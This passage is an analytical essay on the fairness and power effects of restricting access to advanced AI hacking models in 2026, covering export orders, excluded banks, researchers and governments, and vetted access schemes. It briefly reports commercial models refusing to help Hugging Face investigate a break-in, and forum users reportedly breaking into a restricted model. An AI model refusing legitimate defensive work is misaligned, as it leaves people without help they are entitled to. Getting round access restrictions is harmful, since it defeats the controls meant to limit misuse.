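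Foreign users were still being harmed after the order ended. In July, Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) described India as still seeking access to Mythos 5 while its technology ministry tested critical software with other advanced models. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that customers would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when Washington might cut them off.

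### What the excluded people lost

The simplest complaint is that exclusion deprives people of something useful. In 2024 this applied most clearly to people who had lost their speech but were not in Voice Engine's hospital pilot. In 2026 banks, governments and security teams made the same complaint. Germany's central bank argued that European banks couldn't realistically test their defences without Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web. A developer can answer this complaint by admitting more people under supervision, without releasing the model to everyone.

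Competitors of firms with access could also complain of an unfair advantage. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The advantage may be small for banks, since they depend on one another and an attack on one can spread. It is probably larger for security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, because months of practice with the best hacking model could improve the protection they sell. A rival without access could fairly object even if Anthropic didn't intend to favour anyone. The fair remedy is to offer competitors the same terms, which may mean making a favoured firm wait.

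Independent researchers had a different grievance in 2019, which was that most of them couldn't test OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 for themselves. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview, but the EU's AI Office, which has legal duties over such models, could not. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He thought the British institute had proved itself, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". That is a fair reason to start with the British institute, but a new agency can't build a record if developers give models only to agencies that already have one.

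Some people objected mainly to having no say. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe couldn't depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. The open letter's call for democratic rule-making and the senators' questions about standards, notice and appeals were similar complaints. More access wouldn't resolve this objection. A European bank that received Mythos Preview in June still had no influence over whether Washington would take it away ten days later. People whom a release would endanger also deserve a say, but they are harder to consult because most of them don't know they would be at risk.

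### An argument from justice

The more general argument behind these complaints is that keeping people from something valuable that others may use requires a reason the excluded people could accept. Preventing serious harm is such a reason, but once the capability is freely available elsewhere, excluding them no longer prevents that harm, so the exclusion should end.

A developer owes more of an explanation to the people it leaves out if it has argued convincingly that they need protection. Otherwise, it might deny that it owes anyone a reason, since companies choose their customers all the time and a hobbyist who wanted to play with GPT-2 had no obvious right to it. That reply is weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic warned that attackers would soon have similar tools and that defenders needed to act first, then gave the model to some of the people in danger and not to others.

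The explanation given to organisations left out must be one they could reasonably accept, even if they are still disappointed. A small hospital could accept that each new recipient makes a leak more likely and that the companies ahead of it write the software it runs, but not that Anthropic just picked its best customers. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack would affect is an acceptable kind of reason, but the company published no estimates for individual partners, so a rejected organisation can't check how it applied the test.

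Preventing harm justifies keeping out likely attackers. It justifies keeping out honest defenders only when the developer can't tell the two groups apart with reasonable effort, or can't give the defenders access without risking a leak. Both problems were real in April, as the forum users' reported break-in showed. But nationality was a crude way to separate the groups. The June order shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers but didn't distinguish American security researchers from American criminals. The government had narrower worries, such as a South Korean telecoms company that it reportedly considered too close to China. A narrower rule could have addressed that case without cutting off every foreign user.

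Whether a capability is "freely available elsewhere" is the hardest part of the argument to establish, for several reasons:

- The match may be partial. Other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but by Stamos's account they couldn't assemble complete attacks as Mythos 5 could. Restricting Mythos 5 might therefore still prevent harm after restricting Fable 5 had stopped doing so.
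- The match may cost more to use. Kimi K3's recommended 64 processors are a serious obstacle for a petty criminal and a minor one for a government. Holding back a cheaper service would still hinder the criminal, though it would hinder a small charity just as much.
- The match may have better safeguards. GPT-5.5 was a match of this kind, so releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would still have added a danger.

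The argument is therefore strongest against the order on Fable 5. The abilities that alarmed the government were already on sale elsewhere or free to download, so the order kept hardly anyone from getting them. Yet more than 100 American institutions regained access to the more dangerous Mythos 5 on 26 June, while the public waited until July for Fable 5. The government could reply that it trusted the institutions, and that a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might lead to a larger one. The risk of a larger flaw would be a reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't explain why users had to lose a model whose known flaw gave attackers nothing new.

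People excluded from a model also lose less when a good substitute is available. Once researchers could download OpenGPT-2, most of their grievance over GPT-2 was gone, along with most of OpenAI's reason for withholding it. Exclusion is most unfair when the substitute helps attackers more than defenders. Hugging Face came close to this situation when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in at the company.

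These objections don't justify giving everyone the model, because attackers would get it too. A hospital that can't get Mythos Preview may well prefer that its attackers can't either, but it can fairly demand the chance to qualify under the same checks as the partners. OpenAI, for example, could have kept Voice Engine from the general public and still let more hospitals vouch for their patients, as the hospital in its pilot did.

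### Whether vetted access concentrates power

Vetting gives power to whoever does it, because they decide who gets a powerful tool first. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases and export controls concentrate control of AI in a few companies and government agencies. Officials could also use these controls for political ends. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nobody has shown that the June order was further punishment, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss because the order came in a secret letter with no published standard.

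Saxe worries about losing ideas from students and professors, who he says did much of the early work on automated methods of finding flaws. He also points out that officials have feared security tools before. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, and people later raised similar concerns about Metasploit, a program for testing exploits. He thinks openness helped defenders both times. These precedents are encouraging but not conclusive, because Metasploit needed a fairly skilled user, while Mythos Preview can do much of the work alone.

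There are good replies to the charge that restricting access concentrates power. Stimson itself concedes in its analysis that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and in June it asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases. A leak or an open release would also have redistributed power, some of it to criminal gangs. And a repaired browser benefits everyone who uses it, whoever found the flaw.

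Opening a hosted model to the public would not have dispersed much power. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June, but none of them could by that night, because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and that were subject to US government orders. Only releasing the weights for download would take that power away from both the company and the government, but it would also remove their ability to stop an attacker from using the model. Limiting the power of AI companies therefore partly conflicts with limiting misuse.

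Competition between developers offers some protection. The EU could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic kept it waiting, and India tested its software with other models. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said laboratories like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", although he was promoting a rival product at the time. But this protection is limited when the leading developers answer to one government. On 26 June, the day of the exception for Mythos 5, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so.

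Stimson also complains that guarding models distracts governments from repairing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the main US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. But the two efforts needn't compete. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called for defence against AI-enabled hacking to become "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Anthropic was restricting its strongest model at the same time.

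In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models. Applications replace much of the invitation system, which brings access closer to what most excluded defenders had wanted, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.
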